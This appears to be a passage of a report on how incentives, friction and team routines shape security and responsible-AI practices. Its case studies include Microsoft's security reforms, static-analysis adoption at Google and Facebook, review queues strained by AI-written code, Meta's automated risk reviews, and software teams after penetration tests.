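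The product managers thought of themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set, not as gatekeepers. Some assumed that another team had already done the checking, and one trusted that colleagues had "already approved this". If engineers leave the decision to product managers, and product managers leave it to their own bosses, each can behave reasonably while nobody makes the decision.

About 80% of survey respondents said they had taken at least one step to use AI responsibly. The easier steps were the most common, with 47% saying they protected data privacy and 38% saying they asked about a model's limitations. A quarter said they had audited an AI tool, and 14% said they had done adversarial testing or red teaming.

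When asked what stood in their way, 77% of respondents chose a lack of clarity about what responsible use looks like, and 37% chose a lack of incentives. These figures need some caution because 27% chose "none", which adds up to more than 100% with the first figure. Either some people ticked both or there is an error. If the order is right, more people were unsure what to do than felt they had no reason to do it. The password experiments suggest that companies can reduce this uncertainty by saying what they want.

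Smith and colleagues then checked which practices went with which conditions at work, allowing for the size of the company and its industry. They report the results as odds ratios:

- Leadership commitment went with all eight practices, with odds ratios from 1.94 to 4.42.
- Principles for responsible AI also went with all eight. The ratios ran from 1.83 for protecting privacy to 7.06 for taking training.
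- Written policies on generative AI had the widest range, from 2.20 for audits to 14.44 for adversarial testing.
- Clear incentives went with six of the eight. The exceptions were protecting privacy and making AI systems more transparent, for example by documenting them.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people without a committed leader run audits, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 4, the odds for people with a committed leader are 1, so 50% of them run audits, not the 80% that "four times more likely" would suggest.

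Smith and colleagues mistakenly treat an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when they write that some practices became up to fourteen times more likely. If 10% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 62% of people with a policy did. That would still be a large difference, about six times the share, but the estimate is rather uncertain because only about 43 people in the whole survey had done any adversarial testing.

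The results on incentives fit the calculation fairly well. A product manager can read a supplier's privacy terms alone in half an hour, and may do so without a reward. An audit takes other people's time and may delay a launch, so somebody has to make it worthwhile. Asking about a model's limitations doesn't fit this pattern, because it also takes little effort but was linked to incentives. The two practices for which the survey found no link both had odds ratios of 1.55, in the same direction as the rest, so a larger survey might have found one.

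None of this proves that policies or incentives caused the practices. A bank that already has a red team may later write a policy describing its work. Pressure from a regulator may lead a company to introduce a policy, an incentive and an audit in the same month. The same person also reported both the conditions and the practices, and someone who cares about responsible AI is more likely to notice a policy and remember acting on it.

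People also overstate their diligence. In the 2019 freelancer experiment, 30 developers said they would store passwords securely even if nobody told them to, but 14 of them had just submitted an insecure first version. Smith and colleagues had no submitted work to check their interviewees' answers against. Their research received funding from Google, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, though the company did not see their answers.

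A manager who wants to copy the companies with good practices also can't learn from the survey which incentives to try. Its question was whether an employer had "clear incentives" for responsible use, which could mean a bonus, a promotion rule or praise from the boss.

One interviewee described an arrangement that may be better than any of them. At that company, product managers entered every data request in a tracking tool, along with the data's licence and how it was collected. After approval, the entry's number went into the product's record, where security or compliance staff could look it up. Such a system gives a product manager who wants to ship a selfish reason to complete the check.

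### Microsoft and executive pay

Microsoft has twice tried to change these incentives across the whole company. In January 2002, after worms had spread widely through its software, chairman Bill Gates told all employees to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. As part of this effort, called Trustworthy Computing, the company stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while developers took security training and searched their code for flaws. It later made a set of security steps compulsory for its products.

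This was more of an order than a reward, but it changed teams' incentives. Normally a team that spends a month on security falls behind teams that are adding features. During the pause nobody was adding features, so a team lost little by doing the security work.

Twenty-two years later, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, judged that Microsoft's priorities had gone wrong. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The attackers had a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for signing the digital passes that let users into their accounts. A separate flaw let the key open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.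 Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had put it off. At the time of the review, the company still did not know how the attackers got the key.

The Board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. It concluded that a series of decisions pointed to a culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

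The case illustrates an externality. Microsoft made the decisions about the key, but its customers had their emails stolen, about 60,000 from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the break-in using a log of who had opened which mailbox, which Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft had a commercial reason to charge for the log, but customers who didn't pay were less likely to notice an intruder. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge.

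Microsoft's 2002 reform was mainly about flaws in the code it sold, while the 2023 intrusion depended on how the company managed the keys to its own cloud service, a business that barely existed in 2002. The reform may therefore have worked well for the problem it was meant to solve. But Microsoft, which had once told everyone to put security first, had not kept doing so as its business changed.

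The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to publish a plan with dates and hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that the company consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially, so that the two would not compete for resources. Microsoft had done something similar in 2002.

Microsoft had already begun to respond. According to the *Cybersecurity* statement in its 2025 annual report, it launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. When it expanded the initiative, the company announced that part of its top executives' compensation would depend on progress against its security plans. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June that, starting in July, security would determine a third of the individual performance part of each executive's bonus. Microsoft also made security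 a part of every employee's performance review.

That last change may matter more than the executives' bonuses, because engineers and their managers, not executives, decide whether to retire a particular key on time. Executives' bonuses affect these employees only by changing what their bosses ask for and reward.

Linking pay to security can also be a weak incentive. For the year to June 2024, before the new rule took effect, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the company's security failures. He received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he was due, but his total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. Shares expose executives to the company's losses, but much less to customers' losses unless those customers leave or sue.

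Whether tying executives' pay to security works also depends on what the company measures. A company can easily count completed training courses and retired keys, but not the break-ins it prevented. Executives whose bonus depends on milestones have a reason to choose ones they can reach. They may also neglect risks that the milestones don't cover, which might include a new kind of attack on an AI model.

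Most of the favourable evidence on results comes from Microsoft itself. Its *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported "significant progress" on the initiative. Joyce (2024), who had served on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. His opinion is more independent, but he published it in April 2024, a month before the company announced the pay link. The Board never followed up, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

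Attackers still broke into organizations around the world in July 2025 through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. This doesn't show that the reform failed, because the flaws were in a version that customers run on their own computers, and a company with so many products and enemies will suffer some break-ins however well it manages security.

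Even if Microsoft's security clearly improved, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to pay. Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security initiative, and it changed its management, training and performance reviews at about the same time. Measuring the bonuses' effect would require comparing divisions that had them with similar divisions that did not, but Microsoft introduced them for all its top executives at once.

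## How much does the effort of a check decide whether people do it?

A company can also make protections easier to carry out without changing anyone's rewards. Much of the burden of security work is friction, meaning the time, waiting, effort and interruption that a check imposes on the people who must do it. A ten-minute form can take up a researcher's morning if it breaks her concentration, or delay her by a week if someone has to approve it. Reducing friction has produced some very large changes in behaviour, although nearly all the measurements come from ordinary programming rather than machine learning.

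### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against the benefits to themselves and the company. From this, the researchers proposed that people have a budget for the security effort they will put up with for their employer, and that they comply less once they exceed it.

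Herley judged one precaution at a time in his argument about phishing advice. If people have a limited budget of effort, precautions also compete with each other. An engineer who has already sat through a training video and asked twice for access to a dataset may skip a security test that she would have run on a quieter day, even though the test is no harder. Adding a pointless check can therefore lead people to skip a useful one. Beautement and colleagues advised companies to find out how much effort employees will make before they stop complying, and to use that effort on the checks that matter most. But their seventeen interviews cannot show how big the budget is, or whether effort put into passwords leaves less for testing models.

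In later interviews with 126 employees, reported in *Comply or die is dead*, the main reason people gave for breaking security rules was that the rules seemed to conflict with productive work.

People who break a security rule may still care about the risk. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*. They found employees who cared about security but thought they could not follow the official policy, so they devised their own substitute. Security staff and senior managers usually couldn't see these workarounds.

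Suppose a data scientist must keep customer records on an approved server, but getting space there takes three weeks. She encrypts the file and puts it in her own cloud account. She has considered the risk, but the security team cannot check the encryption or delete the file when she leaves. Staff also tend to overestimate how secure such arrangements are. Her managers hear no complaints about the storage policy. If the security team finds the file, the most useful thing it can learn is that the wait for approved storage is too long.

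### What Google and Facebook learned from code warnings

The best numbers on how effort affects whether people act on a check come from static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it. Google and Facebook both had tools that found real faults, but at first had trouble getting engineers to fix them.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to use the tool FindBugs. In 2006 Google ran it every night and put the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual work and mixed old problems with new ones. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers took part in a week dedicated to reviewing the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44% of those warnings, but fixed only 16%.

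Google then posted the warnings in code review, where a colleague reads each proposed change before it enters the main codebase. This also failed, partly because so many warnings seemed wrong or unimportant that engineers stopped trusting the tool. Convenient timing doesn't help much if most warnings aren't worth reading.

The company's later system limited false alarms. Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action after seeing it, even when the fault is real and the developer didn't understand the message. They allow up to 10% of warnings in code review to be effective false positives, a limit they chose somewhat arbitrarily but that turned out to suit developers. They allow none in the compiler, because an error there stops the engineer's work.

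Facebook made a cleaner comparison with a tool called Infer. It first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android codebase, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost none got fixed, although the team thought fewer than 20% were false alarms. Facebook then had the same tool comment on each change during code review, usually within about 20 minutes. Developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported.

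Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A warning about old code made them stop their current work and remember how something else worked, while a warning in code review was about the change they were already working on. The code review warning was also more likely to reach the right person, since whoever wrote the old code might have left the company.

The rise from almost nothing to 70% probably overstates the effect of effort alone. The first figure comes from a few dozen warnings at most, and the two sets of warnings concerned different code. Bugs in code that has run for years have already survived testing and use, so they tend to matter less. In a survey, Google's developers considered 74% of the problems caught by the compiler to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. Some of the warnings that Facebook's developers ignored may not have been worth fixing.

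A machine learning team could apply the same standards to its own checks. A tool can detect with near certainty that a dataset has no recorded source or that a training script contains a password, so it can reasonably block the work until someone fixes the problem. It is less reliable at identifying which of a model's odd answers are dangerous, and a team that lets those uncertain warnings block its runs will soon look for a way to switch the tool off. Facebook accepted more false alarms for security problems than for others, but it sent many of the security alerts to an on-duty security engineer, who could discard the false ones before they interrupted anyone else.

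### Why a busy review team causes long waits

Some checks need a person's judgement, and then most of the friction may come from waiting for that person. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

*average wait = review time × u / (1 − u)*

Here *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on requests. Suppose one reviewer needs half a day per request, so they can handle ten in a five-day week.

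| Requests per week | Share of time in use | Average wait in working days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 9.5 |

Increasing requests from 8 a week to 9.5, or by about a fifth, makes the wait nearly five times as long, because the reviewer can't save idle hours from a quiet day for a busy one. A reviewer with only 5% of the week to spare needs many weeks to clear the backlog from one bad week. A manager may see a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time as efficient, even though teams wait almost two weeks for approval.

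The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary widely, that one reviewer takes requests in order, and that nobody gives up waiting. If every review took exactly half a day, the waits would be half as long. With two reviewers sharing one queue, each busy 95% of the time, people would wait about 4.6 days. If requests bunch up before a launch, as they often do, the waits will be longer. In all these cases, the wait still climbs steeply as reviewers' spare time runs out.

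Because the wait rises so steeply as requests increase, removing a few requests shortens it a lot. If the reviewer with 9.5 requests a week had two fewer, the average wait would fall from 9.5 days to 1.5.

When requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the backlog grows without limit, so the formula no longer applies. In practice, people stop asking for reviews or the reviewer starts skimming.

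### Small experiments and secure defaults

Approval queues suit product launches better than machine learning research. A two-day wait hardly matters to a product team that may launch a few times a year, but a researcher may run many small experiments, each based on the results of the last, so the waits would add up.

Ten half-day experiments run one after another would take five working days without approvals. If each also needed a half-day review after a two-day wait, they would take 30 days, and with a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time they would take 105. The researcher would then have good reason to describe ten experiments as one, or to run them somewhere the reviewer won't see. Approving the whole series once, after a single two-day wait, would cut the total to seven and a half days, but only if the reviewer can tell in advance roughly what the series will involve.

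A secure default avoids most of these requests. The lab gives every researcher a computing environment that already has narrow permissions, logging, approved data and no route to the open internet. Researchers ask for a review only when their work goes beyond it. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely when that is the default and acting insecurely takes more time or effort.

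Google's engineers ignored compiler warnings, so the company's C++ team first fixed every existing instance of a fault across the codebase and then turned the warning into an error that stopped the build. Engineers didn't have to clean up old code, and they could no longer easily add the same fault.

Meta does something similar with repetitive code edits. When a script makes a fully specified edit in many places, the company can approve the script once instead of approving each edit (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Edits written by an AI model may vary, so each one goes through its own checks. A lab could likewise give one approval to a batch of runs that change a single numerical setting, but check each experiment that an agent chooses for itself.

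Defaults also have drawbacks. If the standard environment lacks a software package that everyone needs, requests for exceptions will fill the queue again, and a mistake in the environment affects everyone who relies on it. Someone therefore has to maintain the default. The evidence that this work is worthwhile comes from software engineering, and none of these studies compared research teams with and without a default.

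### More code than reviewers can read

AI has made the shortage of reviewers worse, because it speeds up writing code much more than human reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

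By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Waits grew, but by much less than the queueing formula would predict, because the company mostly kept up by reviewing less. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84% of changes.

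The company undid a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers did not have to make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. This is some evidence that the lost reviews had been preventing few problems. It is weaker evidence about security, because a company undoes a change when it notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

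Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with a system that automatically approves low-risk changes. It excludes sensitive code, predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, has a language model read the change, and runs tests. By default, a change written by a human qualifies only if its predicted risk is among the lowest 5%. The system had approved and merged more than 331,000 changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too.

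The reviews that humans still do may also be getting weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, although the code changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The study interprets this as habit under a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of agent code they could trust, and approval rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

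*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public AI research and development projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. Among the roughly 42 most prolific contributors, who had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, the share of changes that got a review fell below 30%. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and public projects may differ from work inside a frontier lab.

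Automated review has not clearly reduced the load on human reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the more basic concern that a company may have little independent evidence that a change is sound if one model writes it and another approves it. Two models with similar training could miss the same flaw. Tests, conventional analysis tools and a human who owns the code provide a different kind of evidence.

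### Meta's automated risk reviews

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's product risk assessments, which also cover wider harms to people. Previously, human assessors had to approve updates before they could go to billions of users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Humans would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

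Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". His objection is more about incentives than AI. The plan saved teams time, but it also gave them decisions that had belonged to assessors, who had less to gain from a quick launch. A company could save teams time without giving them those decisions, for example by having AI fill in the forms and leaving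 approval with the assessors.

Writing for EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji made the fullest case against the plan in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025). They argued that an AI model can only repeat patterns from its training and so cannot identify new risks, and that a model trained on Meta's past decisions would be as lenient as Meta had been. The first claim is too strong, because current models can reason about a product unlike any in past reviews. The second is more serious, because an automated reviewer that faithfully applies a company's standards will apply them even where they are bad.

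One of their own examples suggests that human reviewers have the same weakness. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Keeping people in the process did not prevent that decision, but it did allow employees to object, and some reportedly did, without success.

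In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. It did not say how many (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing The New York Times, put the number above 100. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them later, and people would still review products with high or novel risks. The cuts reportedly followed executives' frustration that the risk team was slowing down products. Some of the reviews help Meta comply with a 2019 privacy settlement with US regulators, which requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

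By March 2026 Meta was presenting the change as a success. Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta does tens of thousands of these reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours gathering information before starting one. He wrote that AI now usually does a first pass, experts check its accuracy, and the company aims to make manual work "the fallback". He also said the system finds risks earlier and applies rules more consistently. Both claims are plausible, since software can scan a proposal while engineers are still writing the code. But he gave no figures on how many risks the system misses or how often experts overrule it, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews got better or only faster.

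### Is some friction worth keeping?

Since friction drives people to skip checks or work around them, a company might want to remove as much of it as possible. Waiting is the easiest kind to do without. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviews came to take about 3.5 times as long while reviewers wrote fewer comments, so the extra time was apparently spent waiting in a queue rather than on inspection. Filling in the same details on three forms also adds effort without protecting anyone.

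A team's annoyance with a check is poor evidence that the check is useless, since customers may get most of the benefit. A former Meta executive told Allyn and Bond that launching faster with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. Opposition is a form of friction, so a reviewer who never causes friction may not be reviewing carefully.

Effort can also make people think. A product manager who has to write down how a stalker might use a new feature may notice a problem she would have missed if she were only approving an answer filled in by software. This is a reasonable argument for leaving some questions to humans, although Meta has not published a comparison of the two methods. A form that takes effort can also lead a tired employee to copy the answers from the last one.

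Google's compiler errors show that friction can itself be a protection. They make faulty code harder to write, and engineers accept the interruption because the errors are rare, almost always right and usually easy to fix. Meta uses a milder form of friction for code written by bots. After the automated system approves a change, there is a set waiting period in which a human can still reject it, which adds no work for anyone who doesn't object.

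How often a check occurs matters as much as how long it takes. A frontier lab that pauses for a day before giving each new model access to its internal systems loses perhaps a few days a year. Pausing for a day before every training run would take far more time and give researchers a strong reason to avoid the check.

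## What happens to a team's security habits after outside experts leave?

A company that wants better security quickly can hire outside consultants. They often carry out a penetration test, in which they attack a product with the company's permission and report the flaws they find. They may then teach the developers how such attacks work. This gets some flaws fixed, but the developers also need to build the next version more securely, and few researchers have stayed long enough to see whether they do. The best evidence comes from a handful of ordinary software teams.

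### A penetration test and the year after it

*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller et al., 2017) follows a software group after consultants had tested its product and trained its developers. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) gives figures from what appears to be the same case. The product was a web dashboard for analysing business processes. Thirty-seven people in seven teams across Asia, Europe and North America worked on it. They were experienced developers who knew little about security. Their employer, a large software vendor, paid consultants to spend two months attacking the dashboard and reading its code.

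The researchers followed the group for a year from the start of the test. They sent two questionnaires, watched the training, and read the group's internal wiki and its issue tracker, where the group logged tasks and faults as "tickets". Six to ten months after the training, they interviewed 14 developers and managers, as well as the consultant who taught them.

The consultants reported 56 flaws as tickets and rated 24 of them critical. A month later, 23 of the 37 team members attended a three-day workshop with a talk, hacking exercises and a group contest. The developers enjoyed the workshop and worked hard. They fixed only 4% of the flaws before the workshop but about 77% in the two months after it. The rest took more than four months to fix. Türpe and colleagues could not tell whether the workshop or the release schedule caused the increase in fixes.

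The group's routines hardly changed. One team added a few general items to a checklist, such as considering whether a new feature might have created a vulnerability. The group used its wiki for almost everything but added nothing else about security. When the researchers asked about the biggest changes, one developer answered, "They were not that big." None of the developers interviewed could name anyone responsible for the product's security.

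Lack of interest does not explain this well. Of the 37 people asked, 15 answered the first questionnaire, and most of them hoped the test would start a continuous effort to improve security. Those 15 may have been the most interested, but developers also said in the later interviews that the workshop had made them much more aware of the risks.

Türpe and colleagues blame the way the group organized its work. Managers ranked features by how much business they expected them to bring in, and they thought customers would not notice security. They regarded security as a general quality that the teams should take care of, and thought training was enough to ensure this. But the developers worked from the managers' list, which did not include security. One said that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Smith and colleagues found much the same pattern among product managers, with each side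 reasonably leaving the decision to the other.

The 56 flaws avoided this problem because they were recorded as tickets. Managers tracked how many were open and wanted the number to fall so they could defend the product within the company. Poller and colleagues describe the repairs as part of a "stabilization routine". The group already knew how to patch up a product, and it handled the flaws that way while developing features as before. Once the group had closed the tickets, it had no more security work to do as part of that routine.

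During the workshop, the consultant also argued for security, explained what it required and told people to act. This was nobody's job in the group, and nobody took it over when he left. He taught attacks well but rarely joined in when developers discussed how to fix the flaws, and the workshop did not settle who would handle security afterwards. The developers learned more about what could go wrong than about what to do differently when they next built a feature.

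Members of the group agreed that they needed to change but defended the structure that prevented it. They may have had good reasons, since developers value the freedom to organize their own work, and a manager who adds compulsory security tasks takes some of it away. Still, a company can't count on a team to reorganize itself, even after the team understands the problem.

### Could better training do more?

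This was one workshop, and a different kind might have worked better. Weir and colleagues tried a series of low-cost workshops with a facilitator. *Software security in practice* (Assal, Morkonda and colleagues, 2025) credits these workshops with motivating developers to adopt effective security practices. Unlike a single workshop, a series lets developers try something at work and come back with questions. But developers may drop a practice once the facilitator stops visiting, so somebody has to check again later to find out whether it has become a habit.

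Assal and colleagues interviewed 13 developers about their experiences at 15 North American companies. Most had attended compulsory training when they started their jobs, but it usually covered general topics such as passwords and phishing. Only three said theirs had included software security. One company ran regular sessions and later held them less often because, according to a product manager there, people had "started to get it more". This is one person's favourable account of repeated training, and the researchers did not check the company's code.

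Developers preferred to learn about security on the job. At one company, a colleague who found a security problem during code review would walk over to the developer's desk and explain it on the board. Another company had a "security council" of in-house experts who commented on designs. Developers get this kind of help when they can use it, and unlike a course, it continues for as long as the company reviews code.

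### Researchers who joined the team

Consultants see only a product and a few days of training, so some researchers have taken jobs alongside developers to learn why flaws are left in place. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model* (2020), Palombo, Ziaie Tabari and colleagues placed two computer science PhD students in a software company for a total of 1.5 years of research time. The students wrote code, went to meetings and searched old tickets and code for past security problems. They also attacked the company's software and watched how developers and managers reacted to what they found.

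The researchers found that people at the company sometimes knowingly introduced or overlooked flaws because the responsibilities of the product's stakeholders were hard to reconcile. A project poster, *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company* (2019), records two of the reasons people gave. One was that attackers were unlikely to find flaws that had been in an application for years. The other was that fixing everything would cost too much and the company should concentrate on innovation.

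The second reason can be sound for a minor flaw. The first is much weaker, because an attacker may already have found an old flaw without telling anyone, or could look for it tomorrow. A consultant who hands over a list of flaws and leaves would probably never hear either reason.

Palombo and colleagues recommend "co-creation," in which security experts work alongside developers and supply tools that fit the team's existing workflow. They based this recommendation on their observations and did not compare a team that used co-creation with one that didn't.

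### Eight months in one team

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) looks more closely at how a team's habits can change. A PhD student joined a team at a software company as a software engineer about two months after managers told developers to consider security at every stage from design to release. He worked there three days a week for eight months, fixing bugs, building features and reviewing code like any new employee, and kept notes on what he saw.

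The team had five software engineers and made two security-related products. One engineer had a strong background in security and had been there for more than a year and a half. He was a developer with an added security role, somewhat like a security champion, but he also had much of the knowledge of an embedded expert.

For the first three months, the managers' instruction had little effect beyond producing two sets of tickets for checking the products against published security standards. The team worked in sprints, short periods with tasks chosen in advance, but left these tickets out of the sprint plan. The security engineer and one colleague worked on them separately and mentioned them briefly at morning meetings, where people called the work "burning cycles". The security engineer complained that despite all this effort, "nothing is being done about it".

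Managers also asked for a tool to find known vulnerabilities in the third-party software the products used. It found so many that it stopped developers from merging their code, so the team switched it off by default and opened a ticket to deal with the problems later. Google's C++ team had avoided this by fixing existing faults before it let a new check block anyone's work.

Things changed in the third month, when the security engineer drew up a threat model of one product and asked the whole team for comments. Around that time, he and the researcher found several problems with cryptographic keys. In one setup, all customers shared the same key pair. A private key was also stored on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The developers first responded that nobody had advertised the server's address, but they became more interested as they discussed what an attacker could do.

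The security engineer then borrowed a method the team already used to estimate the work a task would take. Each person privately scores the task, people with differing scores explain their reasons, and everyone scores again until they agree. He had the team score the danger of each security flaw the same way. When one developer tried to adopt the others' score just to move on, the lead engineer insisted on an explanation.

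The team held three of these meetings. By the end of the fieldwork, it had recorded 15 security problems besides the compliance tickets, approved eight for development and put six into a sprint. Developers began to bring up security in other work too. Some chose on their own to add checks on user input, and asked colleagues where to find existing code to copy. The team also shelved the design of a feature for an important customer after the security engineer pointed out how an attacker could exploit it.

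Security still came second to features. After adding a few security tickets to a sprint, the lead engineer said, "Okay now let's include some real tickets". The team later postponed two of the scheduled security tickets to handle urgent customer requests. It could not fix another flaw because about 20 customer sites still ran an older system. It also planned a system for creating and distributing separate keys to replace the shared ones, but only got as far as a task to research it.

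### What caused the change?

Tuladhar and colleagues explain the improvement by situated learning, the idea that people learn a skill by using it among others who do the same work. A developer with a question asks whoever knows most about that part of the product, applies the answer, discusses the result, and can then help the next person. After enough repetition, the team has a preferred way of doing that task. The scoring meetings started this process because everyone had to think about an attack on code they knew, while the compliance tickets didn't because only two people worked on them.

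The security engineer also learned from the meetings. Some of his earlier proposals had not suited the product because he didn't know enough about how it worked. He found out from the lead engineer that the exposed key was left over from an old way of installing the product for customers. The team still used that method internally, so it moved the script to an internal server.

The case shows that adding an expert to a team may not be enough. This expert had been on the team for more than a year and a half and had already reported some of the same flaws, with little response. By the time colleagues paid attention, he had management's backing and an official security role, which made them see his advice as part of his job. He had also had time to build working demonstrations of some attacks, and had everyone discussing the flaws in one room. Any of these changes might have made the difference,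 but they came too close together to tell which ones mattered.

The researcher, who was trained in security, also contributed by finding one of the problems with the keys and helping to build the demonstrations. Tuladhar and colleagues list three ordinary features for which the team considered security, and one of them was assigned to him. A company that held the same meetings without adding a security-trained engineer might benefit less from them.

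The two studies of researchers working as engineers also don't independently support each other. *Co-Creation in Secure Software Development* appears to describe the same projects, presenting them as the first and second years of research at one company. If so, the team that Tuladhar and colleagues observed worked at a company where security researchers had already spent a year finding flaws and talking about them.

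Tuladhar and colleagues also report only what happened while the researcher was there, so it is unclear whether the team kept up the scoring meetings after he left. The evidence shows that one team's practices changed within months when people worked on security together, while another group's barely changed after a test and a workshop. It does not show that habits last after an expert who stayed for a long time leaves.

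Some evidence suggests that habits can outlast the people who introduced them. One team still used scripts that former employees had written, even though some of the current developers didn't know how they worked. One developer said of such a script that he would have to read the code, "but it gets the job done". A security check built into a script could survive in the same way. This helps as long as the check remains adequate, but a team that no longer understands it may not notice when attackers find a way around it.

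### A place in the plan, an owner and a visible result

In these cases, the teams tended to do security work when their plans included time for it, somebody was responsible for it, and other people could see the result. The table compares four pieces of work from the two teams.

| Security work | Place in planning | Owner | Visible result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the 56 flaws the consultants reported | Ordinary tickets | Unclear | Falling number of open flaws | The teams fixed almost all of them |
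| Preventing similar flaws in new features | None | Nobody | None | Very little changed |
| Checking products against security standards | Tickets outside the sprint plan | Two engineers | Little that colleagues noticed | The work had little effect on the team |
| Dealing with flaws the team scored together | Sprint planning | The security engineer led the effort | Risk scores and demonstration attacks | Six of 15 tickets entered a sprint |

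Having an owner was clearly not enough. Two engineers owned the compliance work, but they did it on top of their sprint tasks, and nobody else had a use for it. Teams repaired the 56 flaws even though managers had given no clear guidance on who should fix what. They sorted that out informally, probably because managers were watching the total.

Putting security work in the plan gives developers time for it. A developer who does security work outside the plan has to take the hours from her scheduled tasks and will look slow. When the team schedules that work, it agrees to build a little less in that two-week cycle. Visible results affect rewards because a manager can give credit only for work he knows about.

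A visible number can also lead people to stop too early. Türpe and colleagues point out that a penetration test finds only a sample of a product's flaws, so the product may still have many more of the same kind after a team fixes everything on the list. The number of open tickets could fall to zero without any change in how developers wrote code. The consultants had sorted the 56 flaws into 22 types, so a manager could have checked whether the group's habits had changed by counting flaws of those types in features it built after the workshop.

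### Two companies where security was not the main business

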